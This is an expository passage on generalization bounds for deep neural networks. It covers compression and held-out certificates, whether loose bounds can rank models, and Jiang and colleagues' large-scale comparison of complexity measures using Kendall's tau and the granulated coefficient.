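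The code grows slowly because larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens, so the teacher has to make fewer informative selections. When Qiu and colleagues held the loss fixed, the code became shorter while the parameter count rose a hundredfold. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models had a similar effect. With the data fixed at two billion tokens, the bound for character-level models of English text fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, whereas a bound based on counting parameters would have risen.

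If the code length per parameter keeps falling as a power law, the certified gap will eventually vanish. This prediction is an extrapolation, because Qiu and colleagues fitted the law to their five largest models, the largest with about a billion parameters. They also point out that part of the improvement comes from the decoder doing more computation when it retrains a larger model.

### Certificates from held-out data

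A bound computed from an ordinary test set is tighter than most of the bounds these methods give, but it does not explain why the network does well.

Some recent certificates look like theories of generalization but get most of their tightness from held-out data. Bazinet and colleagues certify a network f by way of a second model h, called a surrogate, for which a good bound is available. Whenever f makes a mistake, either h makes one too or the two disagree, so

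test(f) ≤ test(h) + P(f and h disagree)

The disagreement can be measured on images without labels, which are cheap to collect. For a ResNet18 with a test error of 5.8 percent on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| How the surrogate gets its own bound | Bound on the ResNet18 (percent) |
|---|---|
| Training on a random subset, testing on the rest | 17.4 |
| PAC-Bayes | 28.1 |
| Compression | 35.1 |
| A training set reduced to its most informative examples (Pick-To-Learn) | 57.1 |

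A norm-based bound on the same network was about 10²¹ percent. The bound for the best surrogate in the table comes from a plain held-out test, and Bazinet and colleagues note that it does not depend on the surrogate's complexity.

Held-out data also accounts for most of the tightness of the bounds in the PAC-Bayes and compression rows. A prior may depend on some of the training data if one computes the bound on the rest. Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on 50 to 70 percent of the CIFAR-10 training set, then let the PAC-Bayes or compression method change it using other training images. The PAC-Bayes posterior was only 1.6 nats from its prior. The compressed change took about 30 bytes and improved the network only marginally, if at all. These bounds mostly show that a network trained on one part of the data does well on another.

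Göring and colleagues certify a network without a separately trained surrogate. They split the training set into five parts, or folds, and for each fold they train a network on the other four. This *fold network* then supplies the features for a very simple classifier. To classify a held-out image, the classifier looks at the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, finds the k training images with the most similar outputs and takes a majority vote among their labels. The network trained on all the data, called the full network here, can be wrong about a new image only if at least one of these things happens:

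- The vote is wrong.
- The fold network disagrees with the vote.
- The full network disagrees with the fold network.

The probabilities of these events add up to a bound on the full network's test error. The first term measures whether images of the same class lie close together in the network's last hidden layer. The second measures whether the network's predictions follow that arrangement, and the third measures how much training depends on a fifth of the data. Göring and colleagues estimate the first two terms on the held-out fold and the third on the standard test images, without using their labels, and add a margin for sampling error to each term.

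| Data and network | Test error (percent) | Bound (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformer | 12.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected network | 44.6 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.4 | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-100, small vision transformer | 37.1 | 99.3 |

For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Göring and colleagues reported values of 5.7, 1.8 and 1.2 percent for the three terms. Most of the difference between the sum of these terms and the bound comes from the margins for sampling error. For the transformer on CIFAR-100, the terms were 43.7, 20.2 and 35.4 percent.

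They also report bounds of 23.1 percent on ImageNet and 1.4 percent on CIFAR-10, but only for the voting classifier, applied to features from DINOv2, an image model that other researchers had already trained. Since the features are fixed, only the first term remains. The ImageNet figure is an ordinary test-set bound, computed from about 10,000 held-out images on which the classifier had an error of 20.9 percent. Hoeffding's inequality would give a slightly smaller margin, 1.6 points instead of 2.2, even after allowing for the seven values of k that they tried.

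The vote is not needed for the guarantee in the other experiments either, because the labels in the held-out fold are available and one could measure the fold network's error on them directly. That would replace the first two terms with a single one that is never larger. The vote is used to show where a failure comes from. For example, when Göring and colleagues varied the width of a ResNet-18, the first term fell steadily, while the second rose and fell again near the width at which the network could just fit the training data. They conclude that the peak in double descent comes from the network's last layer making poor use of good features.

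In another experiment, a penalty during training pushed images of the same class apart inside the network. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, but test accuracy fell towards chance as the first term got worse. This is better evidence about the causes of generalization than the size of the bound, although the penalty may also have changed other properties of the network.

Göring and colleagues also suggest a reason why PAC-Bayes bounds are often loose. When they added noise to the weights of a ResNet-18, the network's accuracy fell to 67 percent, but voting on its features still reached 84 percent with the same noise. The last layer is apparently more sensitive to noise than the features are, and a PAC-Bayes bound on the weights has to allow for this sensitivity.

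A low bound is also worthless if the theorem behind it is wrong. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. They report an error bound of 30 percent for an unmodified ImageNet network with a validation error of 20 percent. But their theorem allows the model to depend on the training data in any way, so it also covers a function that is right on the training examples and wrong everywhere else. With a million examples spread evenly over 1,000 regions, the theorem would put this function's test error below 40 percent, but the true error is nearly 100 percent. The theorem therefore cannot be correct as stated. Bazinet and colleagues computed the bound for their own networks and got 87 percent on MNIST and 91 percent on CIFAR-10.

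### Which model the guarantee covers

Most of the small bounds apply to a modified model rather than the original trained network. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds apply to noisy networks, those of Lotfi and colleagues apply to networks trained in a small subspace and then rounded, and the requential coding bound covers the student but not the teacher.

How much this matters depends on how different the two models are. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate that Bazinet and colleagues used had a test error of 15.0 percent and a fairly tight bound of 20.2 percent. The original network's test error was only 5.8 percent, but extending the guarantee to that network raised the bound to 35.1 percent.

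The difference matters less when the modified model is the one that people will use. Lamb and colleagues certify language models that classify other models' answers as safe or unsafe. They start from an existing safety model and describe only the change made by further training. For a model with eight billion parameters, the smallest such change takes 80 bits to describe. With a description of this length, the compression bound allows a gap of up to 19 percentage points with 792 examples and one point with 300,000. On the largest of their four data sets, the most compressed classifiers had certified error rates of 17 to 23 percent. A standard fine-tuning method had test errors 2 to 7 points lower, but the bound for the models it produced was vacuous in every case.

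*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies a similar method to a four-billion-parameter model that learns to solve problems whose answers a program can check. A teacher first learns without any limit on its size. A student then learns from the teacher by adjusting only a very small set of numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percentage points of the student's measured accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guarantee applies only to the student, which kept 84 to 97 percent of the teacher's accuracy.

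Both methods treat the original model as part of the decoder, so their guarantee requires that model to be independent of the examples used for the bound. The guarantee fails if those examples were in the original model's training data. Even when it holds, it covers only what the model learned in the last stage of training and doesn't explain how the original model came to generalize.

### What the complexity term measures

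Lotfi and colleagues claimed in the title of their 2022 paper that their bounds were tight enough to explain generalization. Zhang and Louis (2025) dispute this in *Position*, which tests many generalization measures. They computed the 2022 bounds for training sets of different sizes and examined each bound's two parts separately, the compressed network's training error and the complexity term KL(Q‖P).

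The complexity term stayed almost flat as the training set grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The compressed network's training error was large, and it grew with the training set until it was close to that network's test error. This training error therefore made up most of the bound's value. Because the original networks could fit their training data almost perfectly, Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound reflects how well the network was compressed more than why the original network generalizes.

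The complexity term is flat, as expected, because the decision to train a few thousand numbers and round them to a few levels is made in advance, so the description has about the same length whatever the data contain. The bound still falls with more data because it divides the complexity by n, but this would happen for any description of fixed length. A network described in so few bits can't memorize much, so its training and test errors must be similar. Lamb and colleagues found the same pattern in their safety judges. On their larger data sets, the bound depended more on the judge's training error and the damage done by rounding than on the length of the description.

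Requential coding partly meets both objections. Its code length depends on what the model learned rather than on a size chosen in advance. Qiu and colleagues found that models trained on random or endlessly repeated strings had short codes, those trained on images had longer ones, and those trained on text had the longest. When a model went through the same 100 million tokens several times, its training loss kept falling, but the complexity term rose faster. The bound was lowest after about one pass and therefore predicted gradual overfitting. The student also performs about as well as its teacher, so compression does not raise the training loss as it did in the 2022 bounds. For the model with 247 million parameters that reads text character by character, the certified gap was 0.26 nats.

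However, these experiments do not cover the case that first made generalization puzzling. The Inception network was overparameterized and went through the same images many times until it classified them all correctly. A compute-optimal language model has 20 training tokens for every parameter, so it is not overparameterized. When it is trained in a single pass, each batch is also new, so the loss on a batch before the model trains on it is already a fair estimate of the test loss, and there is little gap to explain. Qiu and colleagues have not applied their code to a classifier like Inception. Their results with repeated data suggest that the code would keep growing with every pass, because it records everything the teacher selected, including information the student later lost.

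## The argument that a loose bound can still rank models

For an image classifier that hasn't been compressed or otherwise modified, most bounds computed without held-out data are still far above 100 percent. Many researchers study these bounds anyway, hoping that networks with lower bounds also have smaller generalization gaps. If so, even a bound above 100 percent could help to choose between networks or explain why one generalizes better than another.

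### The slack condition

We can write any bound on a model's generalization gap as the gap itself plus the *slack*, the amount by which the bound exceeds it:

bound_i = gap_i + slack_i

Suppose model i has a smaller gap than model j. The bounds put the two models in the right order if bound_i is less than bound_j, which is the same as

slack_i − slack_j < gap_j − gap_i

Whether a bound ranks models correctly depends on how much its slack differs between them. If every model has the same slack, the ranking is perfect, even if that slack is a million. The ranking is also perfect if the bound is an increasing function of the gap, such as 1,000 times the gap. The bound misranks two models only when the one with the smaller gap has more slack, by at least the difference between their gaps.

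Consider three models with two different bounds on each:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gap | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Loose bound | 40 | 55 | 90 |
| Tighter bound | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The loose bound is vacuous, since 40 means 4,000 percent, but it ranks the models perfectly. The tighter bound is valid and well below 100 percent, yet it ranks A worst, although A is the best model. This happens because A has 0.13 more slack than B, which outweighs the 0.05 difference between their gaps.

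*Kendall's tau*, which Jiang and colleagues use to compare complexity measures with the generalization gap, measures the agreement between two rankings. To calculate it, take the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtract the number they put in opposite orders, and divide the result by the total number of pairs. The loose bound has a tau of 1. The tighter bound orders only B and C correctly, so its tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −1/3.

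Very tight bounds do help rank models. When the slack always lies between 0 and s, the bounds correctly order any two models whose gaps differ by more than s. *The State of Tight Bounds*, a blog post by the machine-learning researcher John Langford, led to a discussion of this point. Langford considers a bound that is always within 0.01 of the true error. The model with the lowest bound then has an error within 0.01 of the best available. But the networks people want to compare often differ by only a percentage point or two, and few bounds are that tight. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds on MNIST were at least 13 points above the test errors, which were all about 3 percent, so the bounds could easily put the networks in the wrong order.

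### What a proof of validity contributes

A proof that a bound is valid shows that the slack is, with high probability, not negative, but not that the slack is similar for different models. A reader commenting on *The State of Tight Bounds* gives the example of bounding the error rate by 1 + θ², where θ is any parameter of the model. This bound is always valid, because no error rate exceeds 1, but it gives no reason to set θ to zero. Any other number could replace θ, including the time of day when training ended.

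The proof of a vacuous bound is therefore not evidence that the complexity measure in it influences the generalization gap, as Jiang and colleagues also say. Zhang and Louis suggest treating bounds for modern networks as diagnostics rather than certificates. Looseness is then not an objection, but the proof also stops counting as support for the measure.

A criterion that excludes 1 + θ² but keeps the margin bounds could be based on how a bound depends on the amount of data. If the norms and margins stay fixed, a margin bound eventually falls below 100 percent as the training set grows, whereas 1 + θ² never does. A margin bound thus establishes that a low norm relative to the margin ensures a small gap when there is enough data. This is a good reason to test the measure on smaller training sets, but it does not predict the result.

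Even a tight bound supports conclusions in only one direction. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that upper bounds have the form "p implies q". Low complexity implies a small gap, but a model with high complexity may still generalize well. Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, gives the cautionary example of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. This classifier can fit any labels and has infinite VC dimension, so ranking models by VC dimension would put it last, even though it can perform well.

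### Model selection before deep learning

Choosing models by a loose bound is older than deep learning. *Structural risk minimization*, a method developed by Vladimir Vapnik, arranges functions in nested classes of increasing VC dimension and finds the function with the lowest training error in each class. It then picks whichever of these functions has the smallest sum of training error and a capacity term, which grows with the VC dimension. This sum is an upper bound on the test error. With 10,000 training examples, the capacity term alone exceeds 100 percent once the VC dimension is above about 3,700. Burges admits that when the bound is not tight for any candidate, one can only hope that it still indicates the best one, and that experiments have to decide.

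In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, from the early 1990s, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 600 small images of handwritten digits, using different strengths of weight decay. Stronger weight decay lowers the capacity but raises the training error, so the bound is lowest at some intermediate strength. The error on 600 test images was lowest at the same strength, where it was 6.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent when there was almost no weight decay. They had to rescale the bound to show both curves in one graph.

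They also tried classifiers that use products of pairs of pixels. These had 66,049 weights, about 110 for every training image, but the estimated capacity of the best one was only 196 and its test error was 0.8 percent. The estimate counts a direction in the space of weights only to the extent that weight decay leaves it free:

capacity = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + γ)

Here γ is the strength of weight decay, and λᵢ measures how strongly the training loss curves in direction i. A direction counts almost fully when λᵢ is much larger than γ, and hardly at all when it is much smaller. Guyon and colleagues introduced this formula by analogy with removing weights. It is not a proven limit on the VC dimension, so the bounds they calculated with it were not strictly guarantees.

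Burges describes a similar result for *support vector machines*. These classifiers separate two classes with the widest possible margin, usually after a function called a kernel has mapped the inputs into a space with many more dimensions. A common kernel has one adjustable setting, its width σ. To choose σ, Burges estimated the VC dimension as roughly D²/M², where D is the diameter of the smallest sphere containing the mapped training inputs and M is the width of the margin. Selecting the kernel with the smallest D²/M² is called radius-margin selection.

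In an experiment with 10,000 training images and 60,000 test images of digits, the resulting bound was about 100 times the test error, but both were lowest at the same kernel width. For the digits 2 to 9, the σ² that minimized the bound was always smaller than the σ² that minimized the test error, but within a factor of two of it. The result for the digit 1 was inconclusive.

Burges also tried a tighter bound, in which the expected test error is at most the expected share of training examples that are *support vectors*, the examples that determine the boundary's position. Removing any other example and retraining leaves the classifier unchanged, so only support vectors can be misclassified when left out. This bound was useless for choosing the kernel width because it had no minimum in the range tested. It therefore resembles the tighter bound in the three-model example.

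The radius-margin bound does not strictly apply to support vector machines either. Its estimate of the VC dimension is proved for a related classifier that does not classify points inside the margin or outside the sphere. According to Burges, the bounds that did cover this kind of data-dependent selection were much looser still. In both experiments, then, selection worked well with a quantity that had no rigorous guarantee, and in Burges's experiment it did not work well with a tighter, proven bound. Both experiments adjusted a single setting of a simple classifier, which is much easier than ranking networks that differ in depth, width and training method.

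### What a complexity measure should explain

Modern networks often have no training errors, so only the complexity term in a bound can rank them. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues set out what a complexity measure would have to achieve. It must be sufficient for generalization, which means that the functions with low values must form a class of limited capacity. The networks that people train in practice must also have low values, which requires that functions with low values can fit real data and that the training method tends to find them.

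They also list three observations that a good measure should explain:

- Networks trained on true labels generalize, and those trained on random labels do not. The measure should be much lower for true labels.
- Adding hidden units can reduce the test error even after the training error has reached zero. The measure should then fall too.
- Two training methods can both reach zero training error on the same data but produce networks with different test errors. The measure should be lower for the network that generalizes better.

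The measure is also expected to grow with the amount of data at different rates for true and random labels. Each additional random label is a new fact to memorize, so the required capacity should grow almost in proportion to the number of examples. With true labels it should grow only a little, because a network that has learned the pattern already fits most new examples. The norm-based measures passed the comparison between true and random labels, but they could not explain why very wide networks kept improving.

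These criteria concern only trends. Neyshabur and colleagues treat any increasing transformation of a measure as equivalent to the original, and describe their method of comparing measures as a "very crude yardstick". They also stress that a complexity value is meaningful only for a given class of functions, such as one architecture. A norm of 10 may correspond to very different capacities in a narrow network and a wide one, so comparing the two requires including the theorem's dependence on width.

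### Ordering models is only one possible use

A measure that orders models correctly may still fail at other tasks, such as tracking changes in the data. When all models are trained on the same number of examples n, a factor of 1/√n in their bounds doesn't affect the order. The norm bounds that Nagarajan and Kolter found to grow with the size of the training set could therefore still rank networks trained on the same data.

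Zhang and Louis compare bounds using a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the network's weights had nearly the same value for all three data sets, although the test errors clearly differed. Another bound, based on the probability that random weights produce a function that fits the training data, ranked two-class versions of the data sets correctly and fell with the test error as the training sets grew. But it does not depend on the optimizer or the learning rate, so it cannot rank two networks that differ only in how they were trained.

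Predicting the value of the gap is harder than either. In the three-model example, bounds of 40, 55 and 90 are consistent with gaps of 5 to 15 percentage points or 0.5 to 1.5. Estimating the gaps would require fitting a curve to models whose test error is known, which requires held-out data. The curve might also be wrong for other architectures or data sets.

Models can also be compared without reducing each one to a single number. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, suspect that bounds lose information when they combine two quantities by a fixed formula. They consider only pairs of networks in which one has both lower complexity and lower *sharpness*, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The *Pareto contradiction rate* is the share of these pairs in which that network nevertheless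 has the larger generalization gap.

For a single measure without ties, tau equals 1 minus twice this rate, so a rate of 25 percent corresponds to a tau of 0.5. With two measures the comparison is less direct, because the rate excludes pairs on which they disagree, which is about half of all pairs if the measures are unrelated. Even a rate of zero can therefore leave many pairs of networks unranked.

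The most ambitious goal is to find a measure that causally affects generalization. If a low value of a measure makes networks generalize better, then lowering it while keeping everything else the same should shrink the generalization gap, but a correlation between the two is not enough to show that it would.

### Why not use a validation set?

To pick the best network, one can set aside some labelled examples and choose the network that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Such a *validation set* ranks networks well because its error estimates differ from the true errors only by random variation. With 10,000 examples, it correctly orders two networks with errors of 9.5 and 10.5 percent about 99 percent of the time, even if their mistakes are unrelated. This takes little computation, since each network only has to classify the examples once.

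Validation error remains a close guide to test error even when many networks are compared. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 validation examples and a billion candidate models, there is a 90 percent probability that every model's test error is at most 6.94 percentage points above its validation error. The finite-class bound gives a smaller margin of 3.4 points. They also give a margin of 0.49 points for a milder case, but for classification errors that case requires models with error rates of about 0.25 percent. If all the models have error rates of at most 5 percent, their formula gives 1.6 points. The guarantee requires that the list of candidates not depend on the validation data. If the search uses validation results to decide what to try next, the count must include every model it might have reached.

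There is direct evidence that validation works better for support vector machines. *An Empirical Evaluation of Simple Performance Measures for Tuning SVM Hyperparameters*, by Duan, Keerthi and Poo, compares several measures that take little computation with *k-fold cross-validation*, which divides the data into k parts, trains k times with a different part left out each time, and averages the errors on the parts left out. For a standard kind of support vector machine that tolerates some training errors, none of the measures chose settings as well as cross-validation did.

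One reply is that there may be no data to spare for a validation set. Guyon and colleagues had only 600 test images, and choosing the weight decay by the bound let them keep these for the final evaluation. This reply is weak for larger data sets. In Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST experiments, test error fell as n^(−0.43), so holding out a tenth of the data would raise an error of 2.0 percent to about 2.1 percent. One can also retrain the chosen network on all the data afterwards. A measure computed from the training data is most useful when labels are scarce and training takes too much computation to repeat for cross-validation.

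A better reply is that bounds mainly serve purposes other than choosing a network. *The State of Tight Bounds* names two, understanding what makes learning possible and designing learning algorithms, and held-out data provides little information for either. A complexity measure that ranked networks no better than a validation set could still be valuable if it showed which property of the networks made some generalize better than others. The evidence for this is harder to obtain, though, because a good ranking is not enough to identify that property.

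### Shared causes and lucky rankings

A training setting can change both a complexity measure and the generalization gap even if the two are not directly connected. Suppose wider networks generalize better, and a measure falls with width only because its formula divides by the number of hidden units. The measure then ranks networks of different widths perfectly, but reducing it at a fixed width need not improve generalization. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from experiments that vary only one or two settings. They also object to comparing networks trained with different shares of random labels, because this changes the data artificially and the result may not carry over to normal training. Two of the tests in Neyshabur and colleagues' work make this kind of comparison.

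Good rankings can also be due to luck. A measure unrelated to generalization has a one in six chance of ranking three models perfectly, so if someone tries forty such measures, six or seven are likely to succeed. Adding models helps only if they differ in more than one way. If the generalization gap falls steadily as width increases, any quantity that also changes steadily with width has a tau of either 1 or −1. A perfect ranking of ten widths may then be hardly more informative than one correct guess of a coin flip. Even a real relationship may hold only for the architectures and training methods tested.

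### Regularizers and explanations

Complexity measures can also suggest *regularizers*, penalties added to the training loss to improve generalization. Validation error cannot be used this way, because validation examples used to adjust the weights no longer provide an independent check. Cheng and colleagues argue that whether penalizing a measure lowers test error is a separate question from whether the measure explains generalization. A good regularizer improves a network in a particular setting, while a good explanatory measure is consistently lower for networks that generalize better, across many settings. They expect a good explanatory measure to be a promising regularizer in many cases, but not the reverse.

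One example is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights. It often improves test performance, but the sum is an unreliable complexity measure because it depends on how the layers are scaled.

Weight decay can partly remove this problem during training. Suppose the squared weights of two neighbouring layers sum to A and B. Multiplying one layer by a and dividing the other by a changes the total to a²A + B/a². The smallest possible total is 2√(AB), however the layers were scaled at the start. Weight decay pushes the network towards this minimum, where the sum of squared weights reflects the function more closely. This may be why Cheng and colleagues find that the norm of the weights can be a useful explanatory measure for networks trained by stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, despite its dependence on scale.

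If penalizing a measure during training doesn't improve generalization, that isn't conclusive evidence against the measure. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make the training loss harder to minimize, so that training never reaches a low value of the measure. The training method may also already keep the measure low, and an explicit penalty would then add little. Researchers can't simply switch off this effect to study the measure on its own.

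## How well forty complexity measures ranked trained networks

Before 2019, researchers mostly tested a new complexity measure on a few networks that differed in one or two training settings. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks, varied seven settings together, and compared how well about forty measures ranked the networks by generalization gap. The measures came from theorems, intuition, or earlier experiments.

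### Training 2,187 comparable networks

All the networks share the same basic design, Network-in-Network, which stacks blocks of three convolutional layers. Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of the seven settings and trained one network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, for a total of 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. The table also gives practitioners' rule of thumb for each setting.

| Setting | Values | Expected to give a smaller gap |
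|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 | smaller batches |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25, 0.5 | more dropout |
| Learning rate | 0.01 to 0.1, or 0.0001 to 0.001, depending on the optimizer | higher rate |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks | more blocks |
| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp | SGD, then Adam, then RMSProp |
| Weight decay | 0 to 0.0005 (0.0003 for RMSProp) | stronger decay |
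| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels | more channels |

They ran this design five times on CIFAR-10 and once on SVHN, a collection of digits cropped from street-level photographs of house numbers.

Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss on the training data reached 0.01. They discarded the networks that never reached this loss, which were fewer than 5 percent of the total. The remaining networks classified more than 99 percent of their training images correctly, but their generalization gaps still varied widely.

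Training every network to the same loss removes an easy way to predict the gap. After a fixed number of passes through the data, networks that learn quickly have fitted their training images more closely than slow ones, and Jiang and colleagues found that the training loss alone can then predict the gap very well. A complexity measure might rank such networks correctly only because it reflects how far training has progressed. Jiang and colleagues used the loss as the stopping criterion because the training error fluctuates more and is the same for all networks once it reaches zero.

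They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it usually generalize better but often could not reach a loss of 0.01, so one could have identified them from the training loss.

The final losses still differed slightly, because Jiang and colleagues estimated each one from 100 random batches instead of the whole training set. Even these small differences correlated with the generalization gap, with a Kendall's tau of 0.149.

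Later studies handle this problem differently. Cheng and colleagues keep only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left 30 of 50 networks for one architecture. This excludes undertrained networks, but the remaining losses may still be below 0.01 by different amounts. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues train every network for 100 passes through the data and average the results over families of related measures. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, none of these averages is far from zero. The stopping rule may not be the reason, since two of their three architectures are also different and some families contain measures whose results have opposite signs.

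### From Kendall's tau to the granulated coefficient

For N networks with measures μ₁, …, μ_N and generalization gaps g₁, …, g_N, the formula for Kendall's tau is

τ = (1 / (N(N − 1))) · Σ sign(μᵢ − μⱼ) · sign(gᵢ − gⱼ)

where the sum runs over all i and j that differ. Tied pairs count as zero. Without ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

Consider four networks with these invented values:

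| Depth | Dropout | Gap (points) | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 blocks | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| 2 blocks | 0.5 | 17 | 60 |
| 8 blocks | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| 8 blocks | 0.5 | 9 | 30 |

Of the six pairs, the measure correctly orders the four that differ in depth but misorders the two with equal depth, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. That value looks moderately good, although the measure always gets the effect of dropout wrong.

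To expose such failures, Jiang and colleagues introduced the *granulated Kendall's coefficient*, Ψ (Psi). They sort the networks into groups that differ in only one setting, such as depth, and calculate tau within each group. The average over all the groups for setting i is ψᵢ, and Psi is the average over the seven settings:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

In the example, ψ is 1 for depth and −1 for dropout, so Psi is zero.

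In the full experiment, each setting has 729 groups of three networks. Psi therefore uses 15,309 pairs, less than 1 percent of the 2.4 million that tau uses. The other pairs differ in two or more settings, and a measure can often order them correctly by following whichever setting has the strongest effect.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a measure that ranks networks only by depth and breaks ties at random. When only depth changed, deeper networks had smaller gaps in about 95 percent of comparisons. Two-thirds of all pairs differ in depth, so this measure reaches a tau of 0.362, nearly as high as that of the path norm. Its Psi is only 0.11 (0.13 on average over the five runs), because it provides no information about the other six settings. On SVHN, depth alone has a tau of about 0.62, higher than the 0.57 of the measure with the best Psi.

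### Overall results

The table gives the results for the main CIFAR-10 experiment. The PAC-Bayes measure is the squared norm of the weights divided by the variance of the random noise that can be added to them before the average training error exceeds 10 percent. The sharpness bound uses the worst-case change to the weights instead of random noise. Magnitude-aware sharpness omits the norm and lets each weight change in proportion to its size. It is 1/α′², where α′ is the largest proportional change that keeps the training error at or below 10 percent in the worst case.

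| Measure | Tau | Psi |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance from initialization | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
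| Noisy oracle, 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |
| Noisy oracle, 5 points | 0.438 | 0.256 |

A *noisy oracle* is the true generalization gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2 or 5 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues use it to judge how difficult the ranking is. For a network with 20 percent error, 2 points is about the sampling error of a validation set of 400 images, and 5 points is about the sampling error of a set of 64. Measured by tau, magnitude-aware sharpness ranks the networks only slightly better than the 5-point oracle, so a small validation set would rank them about as well as this measure does.

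Jiang and colleagues' claim that magnitude-aware sharpness surpasses the 2-point oracle is true only for Psi. Networks that differ in one setting often have similar generalization gaps, so noise of 2 points frequently reverses their order. Noise lowers tau less, because networks that differ in several settings tend to have more widely separated gaps.

The best measure is one part of a PAC-Bayes bound that Jiang and colleagues derived, not a bound in itself. The complexity term of the full bound has a tau of −0.158 and a Psi of −0.059. That term is a sum over all the weights, and its coefficients for depth and width are the same as those of the parameter count. The part needed to make the bound valid therefore made the ranking worse.

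Perhaps surprisingly, networks that took more steps to bring the loss down to 0.1 tended to have smaller generalization gaps. The number of further steps to reach 0.01 was almost unrelated to the gap. The variance of the gradients at the end of training had positive coefficients for all seven settings, but it was less reproducible than most measures. Its average Psi was 0.22 over the five runs, compared with 0.29 in the main experiment.

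### Where each measure fails

The coefficients for individual settings differ much more than the averages suggest. The first row shows how well each setting's rule of thumb predicts the gap.

| | Batch size | Dropout | Learning rate | Depth | Optimizer | Weight decay | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.91 | −0.06 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Parameter count | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
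| Spectral bound | −0.26 | −0.76 | −0.67 | −0.91 | −0.13 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| Path norm | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Noisy oracle, 2 points | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

The measures failed most clearly on dropout. More dropout almost always came with a smaller generalization gap, so a good measure should have predicted its effect easily. But magnitude-aware sharpness had a coefficient of only 0.15, and the sharpness bound had −0.36. The highest coefficient for dropout in the main experiment was 0.38, for the variance of the gradients after one pass through the data. Many norms increased with dropout although the gap decreased.

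The large coefficients in the depth column are less informative than they look because they mostly show whether a measure rises or falls with depth. Any measure that always rises has a coefficient of −0.91, and any that always falls has 0.91. Much of the path norm's Psi comes from depth. Its average over the other six settings is 0.21, and it is almost unrelated to changes in the gap caused by the learning rate. Magnitude-aware sharpness still averages 0.46 over the same six settings.

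Changing only how a measure treats depth can move it from among the poor measures to among the best. The squared product of the layers' Frobenius norms has a tau of −0.297. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that takes the d-th root of this product, where d is the number of layers, and multiplies the result by d. Both versions rank networks of equal depth identically, but the second changes the depth coefficient from −0.91 to 0.91, which raises tau to 0.418 and Psi from 0.117 to 0.378.

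This correction does not solve the problem with width. In *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues trained residual networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 and found that the corrected Frobenius measure rose with width while the test error fell. They also removed as many small weights as possible from each network without sharply raising the training loss. Wider networks kept more weights but a smaller share of their original number, so only the share ranked the networks correctly.

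Even the rules of thumb have coefficients near zero for width and the choice of optimizer. Width changed the generalization gap only slightly, so a low coefficient for width is weak evidence against a measure.

### A valid bound that ranks networks in reverse

The spectral bound has negative coefficients for all seven settings. Its tau of −0.537 means it orders only 23 percent of pairs correctly, far fewer than random guessing would. The theorem behind it still holds, but the bound tended to exceed the generalization gap by much more in networks with smaller gaps.

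The product of spectral norms grew with the number of layers, which explains the result for depth. Networks with two blocks have 7 convolutional layers, counting the output layer, and those with eight blocks have 25, but the deeper network had the smaller generalization gap in most comparisons.

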